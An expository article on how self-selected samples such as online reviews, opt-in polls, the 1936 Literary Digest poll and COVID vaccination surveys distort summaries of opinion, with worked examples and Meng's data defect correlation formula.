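# Summarizing collective opinion when the people giving it selected themselves

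## What a self-selected sample is and why a summary of it can mislead

A self-selected sample is a group of people who decided for themselves to give an opinion. Examples include hotel reviewers, residents who answer a council's consultation, people who joined an online survey panel for the rewards, and chatbot users who click a thumbs-up under a reply. When someone summarizes these opinions as a star average, a percentage or a paragraph, readers tend to take the summary as a description of a much larger group, most of whom gave no opinion.

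The *target population* is everyone whose opinion the summary is supposed to describe. The *sample* is the part of that population whose opinions somebody collected. A *respondent* is someone who answered, and a *nonrespondent* is a member of the target population who did not, whether or not they were invited. *Self-selection* means that people decide whether to answer, so nobody knows their chance of ending up in the sample, and that chance may depend on what they think. An *aggregator* is the person, formula or AI system that turns the many opinions into one result.

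### Drawing lots and taking volunteers

A self-selected sample is usually contrasted with a random sample. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024), a brief for a US federal agency, defines probability sampling as a method that gives every member of the population a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose a pollster draws 100 names by lot from a list of 1,000. Each person has a one in ten chance of being selected, whether angry or content, and the pollster knows this before anybody answers. If all 100 reply honestly, the result can differ from the truth only because of which names happened to be drawn, and the pollster can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

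When people volunteer for a survey, their chances of being included are unknown. Companies that run opt-in panels, the pools of people behind many commercial online surveys, recruit web visitors by offering money or other rewards. People who have no internet access or would never join a panel have no chance of being included. Quotas for age and sex do not fix this, because the company fills them from the same volunteers. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013), by a task force of American survey researchers, did not rule out drawing conclusions about a population from such samples, but it held that the conclusions are only as sound as the assumptions behind them, which the researcher has to state.

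Real polls fall somewhere between random and self-selected samples. A pollster can choose at random whom to contact but cannot make them answer, and some high-profile American political polls now get replies from only 1% or 2% of the people they approach. Bailey and Brick therefore distinguish random contact from a random sample. In one high-quality poll that used random contact, the share of respondents with a postgraduate degree was 12 percentage points too high and the share of young people 10 points too low. Random contact still limits the bias, because the people asked are a fair cross-section of the population. In 2021, Pew Research Center researchers put the same questions to 29,937 US adults, drawn from three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in suppliers, and found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based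 panels*).

### A hotel with 1,000 guests

To illustrate self-selection, suppose a hotel has 1,000 guests in a season. Most like it, and few of them write a review.

| Guests | Number | Share who review | Reviews | Share of all guests | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 700 | 5% | 35 | 70% | 59% |
| Indifferent | 200 | 2% | 4 | 20% | 7% |
| Unhappy | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10% | 34% |
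| Total | 1,000 | 5.9% | 59 | 100% | 100% |

Of the 59 reviewers, 34% are unhappy, compared with 10% of all 1,000 guests. If satisfied guests give five stars, indifferent guests three, and unhappy guests one, the site shows an average of 3.5, while a poll of every guest would have given 4.2. Every review is sincere and the site computes the average correctly, but the result describes only the reviewers well and understates how satisfied the guests were overall.

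A group's share of the reviews equals its share of the guests multiplied by its own review rate and divided by the overall rate. For the unhappy guests that is 10% × 20 ÷ 5.9, or 34%. They are overrepresented because the groups review at different rates. A low response rate alone only makes the result noisier. If all three groups had reviewed at 5.9%, the reviews would have matched the guests apart from chance variation. A bigger hotel with 10,000 guests and the same review rates would get 590 reviews, but 34% of them would still come from unhappy guests.

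A reader can't see this from the reviews alone. A much worse hotel, where 339 guests in 1,000 were unhappy and everyone was equally likely to write, would also collect about 59 reviews, in the same proportions. To tell the two hotels apart, the reader needs to know something about the guests who didn't write reviews.

The example fits a known pattern. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (Zhu, Lo and colleagues, 2022) defines self-selection bias in online ratings as the tendency of people with very good or very bad experiences to give feedback more often than people with moderate ones. The error could also favor the hotel. If delighted guests were the most likely to write reviews, the same calculation would overstate how much guests liked it.

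### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The most famous case is the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine. The magazine had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing out mock ballots and counting the ones that came back. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million and got back nearly 2.4 million. Its final table, which the website History Matters reprints, gave 1,293,669 votes to the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 972,897 to President Franklin Roosevelt, or 57% to 43%. The editors stressed that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Roosevelt then won 62.5% of the two-party vote, 19.6 points more than in the magazine's poll.

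Most people on the *Digest*'s mailing list voted for Roosevelt, according to Lusinchi's (2012) *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, although textbooks usually blame the list for the poll's error. The *Digest* took most of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, and the usual explanation is that people with telephones and cars during the Depression were well off and voted Republican. The pollster George Gallup, who had called the election correctly with a far smaller sample, repeated this account for decades. Lusinchi checked it against a May 1937 survey by Gallup's own organisation, which asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. After weighting the answers, he found that 53.9% of people with a telephone or a car had voted for Roosevelt. He put Roosevelt's two-party share among everyone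 on the mailing list at 56.6%.

The Literary Digest's 1936 mailing list was more Republican than the electorate, which accounts for 5.9 points of the poll's error. The other 13.7 points came from nonresponse, because nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. If everyone on the list had replied, the magazine would have predicted the right winner.

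The exact split is less certain than those decimals suggest. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas instead of choosing people at random, and 64% of the people who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi had to weight the data heavily to correct for this and guess at the right correction for nonrespondents. In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire made a rough calculation from the same survey that attributed more of the error to the list (11 points) than to nonresponse (7 points), the reverse of Lusinchi's result. Both agree, though, that Roosevelt would have been ahead if everyone had returned their ballots.

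The editors knew about this problem. In 1932 their ballots had shown the Republican, Herbert Hoover, winning Massachusetts and Rhode Island. They suspected that Democrats there were not sending their cards back, so they predicted that Roosevelt would win both states, and he did. In 1936 they again thought Landon's share in the two states looked too high, but this time they predicted that he would win both, and Roosevelt won them.

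Baker and colleagues say that public polling turned towards random sampling after this failure and a second one in 1948, when the three leading pollsters, all using quota samples, predicted the wrong winner.

### Selection on traits and selection on opinions

Income alone does not explain who returned the ballots, because Landon's supporters replied at a higher rate than Roosevelt's even among people with the same possessions. Among people who owned both a car and a telephone, Lusinchi estimates that 34.5% of Landon's supporters replied, against 16.9% of Roosevelt's. Among those who owned neither, the figures were 40.5% and 24.5%, though that group held only 77 people and the gap could be due to chance. Lusinchi suggests that opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal had a grievance and used the *Digest*'s ballot to express it.

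Under *selection on observed traits*, known groups take part at different rates, but within each group taking part is unrelated to opinion. Suppose a hotel has 800 leisure guests, of whom 5% are unhappy, and 200 business guests, of whom 30% are unhappy, so 100 guests, or 10%, are unhappy overall. If 5% of leisure guests and 20% of business guests write reviews, regardless of opinion, each group supplies 40 reviews. Of those 80 reviews, 14 are unhappy, which gives a raw figure of 17.5%. Anyone who knows the guest list can correct this by weighting each group's reviews by its share of guests. The weighted figure is 80% of 5% plus 20% of 30%, which is the true 10%.

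Under *selection on the opinion itself*, taking part depends on the opinion even among people who are alike in every recorded trait, so weighting on those traits cannot fully correct the summary. If the same guests review at 20% when unhappy and 5% otherwise, whether they came for work or for pleasure, 31% of the reviews are unhappy. The same weighting lowers that to about 27%, still far above the 10% of guests who are unhappy, because both the leisure and the business reviews overstate unhappiness within their own group.

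Statisticians write the dividing line as an equation. With *y* for a person's opinion and *x* for the recorded traits, weighting needs

P(takes part | *y*, *x*) = P(takes part | *x*).

*Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) presents a method for volunteer samples that assumes, among other things, that people with the same known traits are equally likely to take part whatever their opinions. The sample alone cannot confirm this because it does not include the opinions of the people who stayed away.

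Survey researchers call a failure of that equation *nonignorable nonresponse*, and the size of the bias it causes depends on the question. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, looked for it in the 2024 American National Election Study, a large academic survey. They used each respondent's rating of the interview as a rough sign of how reluctant that person had been, then extended the trend from eager respondents through reluctant ones to people who never answered. When they assumed that 65% of those approached did not respond, their estimate of the share "not satisfied at all" with their lives rose from 2% to 15%. No answer on the death penalty moved by more than a percentage point. The life-satisfaction figure depends heavily on the assumption that the trend continues among people nobody interviewed, and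 the researchers offer it as an illustration, not a final estimate. Still, the difference between the two questions is a reason to doubt that any sample is simply "representative", because the same respondents may represent the country well on one question and badly on another.

Self-selection also affects surveys about voting. The data collection *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares* presents evidence that Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to respond to political surveys during the 2020 campaign, and less likely to finish the election study if they started it.

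### Three groups a summary might describe

Whether a summary is wrong depends on which group of people it is taken to describe. There are at least three possible groups: the people who spoke, the people who had the experience, and the people whom a decision based on the summary will affect. For the hotel, these are the 59 reviewers, the 1,000 guests, and a looser group that includes travellers who have yet to book and staff whose jobs may depend on the rating. The statement "34% of reviewers were unhappy" is true, but it becomes false if "reviewers" is changed to "guests".

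The *Digest* tally was likewise a fair record of the views of the people who posted their cards. It did not accurately represent the 45.6 million who voted, and it did not cover the millions more who could not or did not vote but were still governed by the winner. In a consultation on closing a street to cars, the people who write letters, the people who use the street and the people on the next street who would get the diverted traffic may want different things. Better statistics can help a summary represent a chosen group more accurately, but they can't settle which group ought to count, because that is a dispute about values.

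### Training from human feedback

Developers of AI systems also summarise opinion when they train a model on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method. A developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions, and people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developer fits a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If 70% of the people who judged a pair chose A, the best fit puts A's score about 0.85 above B's. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. These scores summarise the preferences of the *rater pool*, the people who did the comparing. Most of them are hired workers;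 others are users who click a thumb or choose between two replies. AI models now supply some of the comparisons too, but leading laboratories still highly value the human ones. Lambert lists who the raters are, and how many would be needed to represent a given population, among the field's open questions. If users who click want something different from users who never do, a reward model fitted to the clicks will tilt the AI's behaviour towards what the clickers want, much as the unhappy guests skewed the hotel's average.

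## Who writes reviews and ratings, and who stays silent

Before a guest's opinion counts towards a hotel's average, the guest chooses the hotel, stays there, decides the stay is worth writing about, and picks a number of stars, usually with other guests' ratings visible. People who would have disliked the hotel tend not to book it, which researchers call *acquisition bias*. Most guests write nothing, and if those with moderate opinions are the most likely to stay silent, the result is *underreporting bias*.

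Acquisition bias usually raises the average rating. Good or bad luck during the stay, such as a free upgrade or a noisy neighbour, also affects ratings. Underreporting and the ratings already on the page can each move the average in either direction.

### Buying and then writing

People mostly buy what they expect to like. Someone who hates horror films rarely buys one, so a horror film's reviews leave out people who would have given it one star. Whether this is an error depends on whose opinions the summary is meant to represent. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2018) points out that a shopper who already wants the product may care only about what other interested buyers thought.

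Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. More than 70% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. Five stars was the most common rating, and one star was more common than the ratings in the middle, a pattern known as a J-shaped distribution. The researchers considered three explanations: tastes might be that polarised, reviewers might exaggerate, or people with moderate opinions might not be writing reviews.

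Researchers gave the same music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it, and 60 did. Of those, 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one. On Amazon, nearly half of the CD's reviews were five-star and 17% were one-star. The students' average rating was 3.12, compared with 3.54 on Amazon.

The students had not bought the CD, so the gap in averages reflects both acquisition bias and underreporting, and perhaps differences between students and Amazon's customers. It also comes from a single CD. The shapes of the two distributions are more informative. Acquisition bias could explain why Amazon had more five-star ratings, but not why it also had more one-star ratings. This suggests that people with moderate opinions were less likely to post reviews, and the students who felt most strongly about the CD also said they were the most willing to post one.

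Hu and colleagues put the two biases into a model they call "brag-or-moan". A person values the product at *q* + *v*, where *q* is its average quality across everyone and *v* is personal taste, which follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. People buy if their valuation is above the price. Buyers then write a review only if their valuation is below a lower cutoff (they moan) or above an upper one (they brag). With many reviews, the average settles at *q* + Λσ, where

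Λ = [φ(*a*) − φ(*b*) + φ(*c*)] / [Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*) + 1 − Φ(*c*)].

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the price, the lower cutoff and the upper cutoff, each measured in standard deviations from *q*. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The denominator is the share of all people who write a review.

Suppose *a* is −1, *b* is −0.5 and *c* is 1. Then 84% of people buy and 31% write a review, and the average is 0.43 standard deviations too high. If every buyer wrote a review, it would be 0.29 too high, so here underreporting makes the inflation worse. But if people also wrote about milder complaints, raising the lower cutoff to *b* = 0, the average would be 0.17 too high. The average is exactly right only when φ(*b*) = φ(*a*) + φ(*c*), which would be a coincidence. The model makes the crude assumption that people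 know how much they will enjoy a product before they buy it.

### Do unhappy customers speak up?

A comparison among buyers gives the opposite result from the CD experiment. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, analysed 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Customers who came to the website on their own to write a review gave 3.88 stars on average, while those who responded to an email asking for one gave 4.3.

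The two results are consistent because they compare different stages. Hu and colleagues asked people who might never have bought the CD, so their comparison includes acquisition bias. The retailers emailed only verified buyers, which largely removes that bias, and the remaining difference suggests that dissatisfied buyers are more likely to write unprompted. The 4.3 average still leaves out buyers who ignored the email.

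*Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) reports that hotel guests are more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, though this is less true of people used to posting reviews. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the empirical research, cites a study by Karaman in which very unsatisfied hotel customers posted more often than very satisfied ones.

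Unhappy buyers on eBay seem to have kept quiet. More than 99% of feedback on the site is positive. Nosko and Tadelis (cited in Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub's 2024 paper, *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*) found that over 90% of the sellers they studied between 2011 and 2014 had a score of at least 98% positive. Dellarocas and Wood (described in Sterner) tried to infer what silent buyers thought from the timing of feedback and from sales where only one side had left any. They estimated that buyers were satisfied in just 78.9% of transactions.

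Fear of retaliation was one reason buyers stayed silent. Until May 2008, an eBay seller could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one too, and Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers did so after about 40% of negative reviews. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because the near-perfect scores that Nosko and Tadelis found date from after eBay ended the practice. Some of those scores may have been deserved, since Hui and colleagues found that negative reviews halved after the change and attributed this to sellers making more effort.

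If disappointed buyers tend to say nothing, silence is evidence about a seller. A seller with 100 sales might have 60 positive ratings, one negative rating and 39 silent buyers. The usual score counts only the 61 buyers who left ratings and comes to 98% positive. Dividing the positive ratings by all sales gives 60%. Some of the silent buyers were content but busy, so 60% is not the satisfaction rate, but it distinguishes this seller from one with 90 positive ratings, one negative rating and nine silent buyers, who scores 90% on this measure and 99% on the usual one. The calculation requires the total number of sales, which the site knows but a reader who sees only the ratings does not.

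### Why some sites are more polarised than others

Much of what researchers believed about online ratings came from Amazon, which supplied the reviews for 30 of 64 studies covered by earlier meta-analyses. Schoenmueller and colleagues assembled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms to see whether ratings elsewhere looked like Amazon's. They measured *polarity*, the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale (one and five stars on a five-star site). If people used all five ratings equally, polarity would be 40%. More than two-thirds of the platforms were above that, including Amazon and Airbnb. Netflix, the film site MovieLens and the beer site RateBeer averaged below 30%. Nearly all the platforms had more positive ratings than negative ones.

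Schoenmueller and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how selectively people review. Someone who rates every beer they drink will rate a lot of ordinary beer, while someone who writes one review a year probably saves it for something wonderful or awful. The number of reviews per reviewer accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms. But that comparison covers only 22 platforms, which also differ in what they sell, how they make money and how long their rating scales are.

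A comparison within Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, avoids most of those differences. For the same restaurants, the least frequent quarter of reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, compared with 36% for the most frequent quarter. Frequent reviewers might just eat out more, so the researchers also surveyed 95 Yelp reviewers about their restaurant visits. Those who posted more often also reviewed a larger share of the restaurants they visited. In a separate experiment, people told to review the last product they had used gave fewer extreme ratings than people who could pick any product. This is the best evidence that choosing what to review makes ratings more extreme, because the groups differed only in whether they had that choice.

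Stoikov and colleagues found the same change in 4.7 million Yelp restaurant reviews. Users with fewer than five ratings mostly gave five stars, with a second peak at one star. Users with five or more ratings most often gave four stars. The researchers take this as a sign that underreporting fades once people are used to the site, but that acquisition bias may remain, since even regular reviewers choose restaurants they expect to like.

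Columbia Business School's summary of the 25-platform study includes the researchers' advice that sites should give frequent reviewers more weight in the average. That would make ratings less extreme, but it might not make them less positive. At 63% of the Yelp restaurants where frequent and infrequent reviewers differed, the frequent reviewers' ratings leaned more positive.

### Early buyers and falling ratings

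Acquisition bias can change over a product's life. The first people to buy a new novel are often fans of the author, and later buyers are harder to please. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books from publication until the paperback came out or the study ended. The running average fell over time for 71% of them, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for the rest. The curve they fitted to the whole sample was roughly

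average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156 × weeks since release).

The fitted curve starts at 4.31 stars and falls towards 3.89, with half the drop in about the first four and a half weeks. Because the first few reviews might have come from the author's friends or the publisher, Li and Hitt dropped the first five for each book and fitted the curve again, with almost the same result. Ratings were also more likely to fall if the author had published many earlier hardbacks. Li and Hitt used the number of earlier hardbacks as a rough measure of how many fans an author had, so this result supports their explanation.

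For 427 of the books, the average dropped below its long-run level before recovering, typically between the sixth and nineteenth weeks. Li and Hitt think the early praise attracted readers who were not fans and who then wrote disappointed reviews.

Ratings may also fall because people can see earlier ratings. In the retailers' data, volunteers' ratings fell by about 0.0125 stars with each additional review of a product, or roughly a quarter of a star by the twentieth, while emailed customers' ratings stayed flat. If early buyers simply liked the products more, the emailed ratings should have fallen too. One difference was that volunteers could see earlier ratings throughout, whereas emailed customers wrote on a page that didn't show them. Askalidis and Malthouse therefore suspect that visible ratings affected who chose to write, what they wrote, or both. Their retailers sold things like electronics,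 bedding and jewellery, which have fewer devoted fans than novelists do, so Li and Hitt could still be right about books.

### The effect of ratings already on the page

The influence of earlier ratings on later ones is hard to detect in ordinary reviews, because good products get good ratings early and late, so later reviewers will agree with earlier ones even if they never look at them. Muchnik and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on a social news site where users vote on one another's comments. They gave an artificial first upvote to some comments chosen at random, so those comments were on average no better than the others.

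According to Sterner, a positive first vote made later positive votes 32% more likely. A negative first vote led to more negative votes, but users also added positive votes that partly offset them. Askalidis and Malthouse report that the positive first vote raised final ratings by 25% on average. Because the first votes were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that early votes can raise later ones. The size of the effect may be different for hotels or books, since voting on a comment takes one click, and even on the news site the effect varied with the type of content.

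Which ratings people see also affects the ratings they give. Han and Anderson, whom Sterner also cites, found that new Tripadvisor reviews correlated with the most prominently displayed ones, but that the correlation had almost disappeared by the third review on the page.

Karaman concluded that conformity can make hotel reviews more representative. This can happen if people with extreme opinions move towards the middle. Reviewers may also be more polite in public than in private. *The Platform Matters*, which compared hotel guests' posted ratings with their survey answers, found less bias in who posted on Tripadvisor, but people who had given negative survey answers posted more positive ratings there. If some guests hold back in public, the average rating will be inflated even when the people who post are representative of all guests.

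### Errors that more reviews can and cannot cure

Sterner treats each rating as the seller's true quality plus an error, and sorts biases by how they affect the errors. Some biases shift the average error away from zero, while others only spread the errors out. Social influence makes one reviewer's error depend on another's.

Random noise only spreads ratings out. One reviewer may be in a bad mood and another feeling generous, but these differences cancel over many reviews. Acquisition bias, underreporting and fake reviews shift the average. Estimates of the share of reviews that are fake range from 5% to 33%, depending on the site and the detection method.

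If the errors are independent, with an average of *b* and a standard deviation of *s*, the expected squared error of an average of *n* ratings is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

Collecting more ratings reduces the error due to chance but not the bias due to who chooses to rate. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star around an average that is 0.4 stars too high. Chance adds a typical error of 0.2 stars with 25 ratings and 0.02 stars with 2,500, but the bias is 0.4 stars in both cases. A reader could easily mistake the stability of the larger sample's average for accuracy.

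Social influence also makes collecting more ratings less effective at reducing noise. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the noise term becomes *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*, which never falls below *rs*². With a correlation of just 0.05 and the same one-star spread, chance error stays above 0.22 stars however many people submit ratings. Hiding earlier ratings until someone has submitted their own works better than collecting more ratings, although reviewers may remember what they read before they bought.

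The same factor can affect both how people rate something and whether they write a review. Brandes and Dover found that when it was raining at home, hotel guests were more likely to write a review and gave lower ratings. Reviews written in bad moods are therefore overrepresented, which lowers the average rating.

Sterner is inconsistent about whether more reviews can cure selection bias. One of the survey's numbered findings is that more reviews do not automatically correct it, but the conclusion lists selection among the problems that volume solves. The finding follows from the equation. More reviews reduce selection bias only if they come disproportionately from the kinds of people who were staying silent. Paying customers to review, or reminding them to, is meant to bring in those people.

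### Whether readers can make the correction themselves

Biased reviews would do little harm if readers could correct for the bias. Suppose how much people like a hotel is spread evenly from one star below the average to one star above, and only the half who like it most book. The average guest then likes the hotel half a star more than the average person would. If every guest writes an honest review and the ratings average 4.0, a reader who knows all this can subtract 0.5 to find that the average person would give the hotel 3.5.

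Economists have modelled whether customers can learn a product's true quality when only people who value it highly buy and review it. In models by Besbes and Scarsini and by Acemoglu and colleagues, summarised in *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2024), later customers do learn it under certain conditions. Besbes and Scarsini consider both customers who use the entire history of reviews and customers who use only a summary, such as the average rating. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider summaries.

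An average of self-selected reviews can still be informative if readers know its bias, just as a clock is still useful to someone who knows it runs ten minutes fast. But to know the bias in the hotel example, readers need to know how much tastes vary and which people booked. Who booked depends on the price and the ratings shown at the time, and both may have changed since.

If some guests stay silent, readers also need to know how likely guests with each opinion were to write a review. Otherwise, no matter how many reviews they read, a good hotel whose unhappy guests are the most likely to write can look the same as a much worse one.

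Li and Hitt tested whether book buyers correct for the enthusiasm of early reviewers. If they did, sales would depend on a book's long-run rating but not on the temporary boost from early fans. Sales rose with both. A temporary excess of 0.23 stars was associated with 12% higher sales, about the same increase as from cutting the price of a $17.24 book by $4.71. For books whose ratings later dipped, Li and Hitt estimate that about 135 people per title bought by mistake in the first six weeks.

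Those figures are approximate because Li and Hitt estimated sales from Amazon's sales ranks. Excitement about a new book could also raise both its ratings and its sales without one causing the other. The link remained when they compared week-to-week changes within the same book, so a general decline in both is unlikely to explain the result.

Even readers who reason well can go wrong if they read only a few reviews. One survey that Baek and colleagues cite found that 76% of customers read between one and nine before buying. In their model, customers see only the newest reviews, and every buyer writes one. Fewer people buy when a bad review is at the top, so it takes longer for a new review to replace it.

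To see how strong this effect can be, suppose customers read only the top review. Half of them buy if it is positive, and a tenth buy if it is negative. A positive review stays at the top for two customers on average, and a negative one for ten. If 20% of all reviews are negative, 56% of customers will see a negative review at the top. Customers' beliefs never settle on the truth, however many reviews the site collects, because each new customer reads only the top one.

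Baek and colleagues leave acquisition bias, the optimism caused by keen buyers, out of their main model by assuming that readers can separate a reviewer's personal taste from the product's quality. When they included it in a simulation, the pessimism caused by showing the newest reviews first could outweigh this optimism. Showing each customer a random set of reviews removes that pessimism, but old reviews can mislead if a hotel has since improved or declined. In their analysis, choosing at random from a larger set of recent reviews did better than either approach.

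## How much error self-selection causes in a large sample

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error in a sample's average, whether or not the people in it selected themselves. The error depends on how strongly taking part is correlated with the opinion, what share of the population took part, and how much opinions vary. Researchers can use the formula to work out how small a random sample could be and still match the accuracy of a huge self-selected one.

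### Deriving the formula

Each member of the population has two numbers, *R* and *G*. *R* is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. *G* represents the person's opinion. For the hotel, it can be 1 if the person is an unhappy guest and 0 otherwise. The share of the population in the sample is *f*, which is also the average of *R*.

The sample's average opinion counts *G* only for people whose *R* is 1, so it equals the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* gives the error:

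error = [average of (*R* × *G*) − *f* × average of *G*] / *f*.

The part in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance is always the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Call the correlation ρ and the standard deviation of the opinion σ. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), because *R* is 1 for a share *f* of people and 0 for the rest. Substituting these and simplifying leaves

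error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. When people with high values of *G* are more likely to be in the sample, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. The formula is only algebra, so it holds for any sample, however people entered it, as long as their recorded answers are true.

For the hotel, where 33.9% of reviewers but only 10% of guests were unhappy, the error is 0.239. *f* is 0.059, which makes the square root 3.99, and σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. Dividing 0.239 by 3.99 × 0.3 gives a correlation of about 0.20.

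Random sampling works because it keeps this correlation tiny, typically about 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size. That is 0.03 for the hotel and 0.00007 for the 230 million Americans who could vote in 2016. When people select themselves, the correlation need not be smaller in a larger population.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of people chosen at random who would give the same expected squared error. For a random sample of *m* people, that error is about σ²/*m*, provided *m* is a small part of the population. For the self-selected sample it is ρ² × (1 − *f*)/*f* × σ², where ρ² is strictly an average over repeated samples. Setting the two equal cancels σ² and gives

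*m* ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ².

For the hotel this comes to 1.6, so a reader can estimate the share of unhappy guests from the 59 reviews about as well as from fewer than two guests picked at random. A hotel with 10,000 guests and the same review rates has the same *f* and ρ, so its 590 reviews are also equivalent to a random sample of 1.6 guests.

Meng's *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science* applies the formula to COVID testing. Suppose New York State tested 10,000 of its 19.4 million people, and those at high risk were slightly more likely to get a test, with a correlation of 0.005. The results would measure the infection rate about as well as testing 20 people chosen at random.

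Size does help once a sample covers most of the population. Meng compares a random survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to self-reported records covering 80%. The records have the smaller error unless the correlation between being included and the answer given is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. But covering half the population may not be enough. With a correlation of 0.05, answers from 115 million people, half of those eligible to vote in the US in 2016, would be as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

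Survey reports often quote another figure that is also called the effective sample size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this older measure, from the statistician Leslie Kish, covers only the extra random error that unequal weights cause. It does not account for selection bias that remains after weighting.

### The 2016 US election

Meng estimated the correlation for the 2016 presidential election from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey that drew most of its respondents from opt-in panels. He took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters and compared each candidate's support among them with the official result in each state. The correlations were centred near zero for Hillary Clinton and near −0.005 for Donald Trump, so Trump's supporters were less likely than other voters to be in the sample.

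He then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he guessed might include answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, the pooled answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error is less than a tenth of a percentage point for 2.3 million people and 5 points for 400.

A correlation of −0.005 is not negligible, because correlations cannot be large when so few people take part. If 1% of an evenly divided electorate replied and all of them supported the same candidate, the correlation would be only 0.1. A correlation of −0.005 means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else replied. In a tied race, his supporters would then make up 47.5% of the sample.

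The figure of 400 is an illustration, because nobody pooled the polls and Meng used unweighted data, whereas pollsters usually weight their results. The figure also depends heavily on the gap in reply rates. If the gap were a tenth as large, the pooled answers would be as accurate as 40,000 random ones.

The states provide better evidence that the problem was real. If the correlation is the same in every state, the ratio of a self-selected sample's error to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the state's population. At a correlation of 0.005, the ratio could reach 18 in California, with about 14 million voters, but only 6 in Oklahoma, with 1.4 million. Trump's results came close to this pattern, but Clinton's did not.

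Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024, using 60,000 respondents whom the survey company had matched to American adults on traits such as gender and race. Among confirmed voters, the average correlation for Trump was −0.0030, compared with a more precise figure of −0.0045 for 2016. Chooi also calculated effective sample sizes from all the respondents before weighting. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming to a random sample of 17. These figures overstate the effect of nonresponse, because some respondents were undecided or did not plan to vote, which also lowered Trump's share. But even when Chooi counted every "not sure" answer as a vote for Trump, the survey underestimated his share in every state.

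### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can rarely check a survey of opinions against the truth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they could check surveys about one behaviour, getting vaccinated, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was collecting vaccination counts from state and local offices. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used these counts to test three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine.

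Delphi-Facebook, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, was the largest of the three surveys. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023) describes how Facebook chose a random sample of its active users each day and showed them an invitation at the top of their news feeds. People selected themselves first by joining Facebook and then by accepting the invitation. For its Household Pulse survey, the Census Bureau sent texts and emails to a random sample of the households for which it had a mobile number or email address. Axios-Ipsos, which was much smaller, drew on a panel that the polling company Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.

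The table's effective sample size for Axios-Ipsos comes from *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). The other figures come from Bradley and colleagues.

| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Share of invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
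| Error by mid-May 2021 | 17 points too high | 14 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Effective sample size | Under 10 in April 2021 | Under 1% of responses by May 2021 | Median of 859, February to May 2021 |

The ranges around Axios-Ipsos's estimates included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while Household Pulse's ranges missed it in almost every wave.

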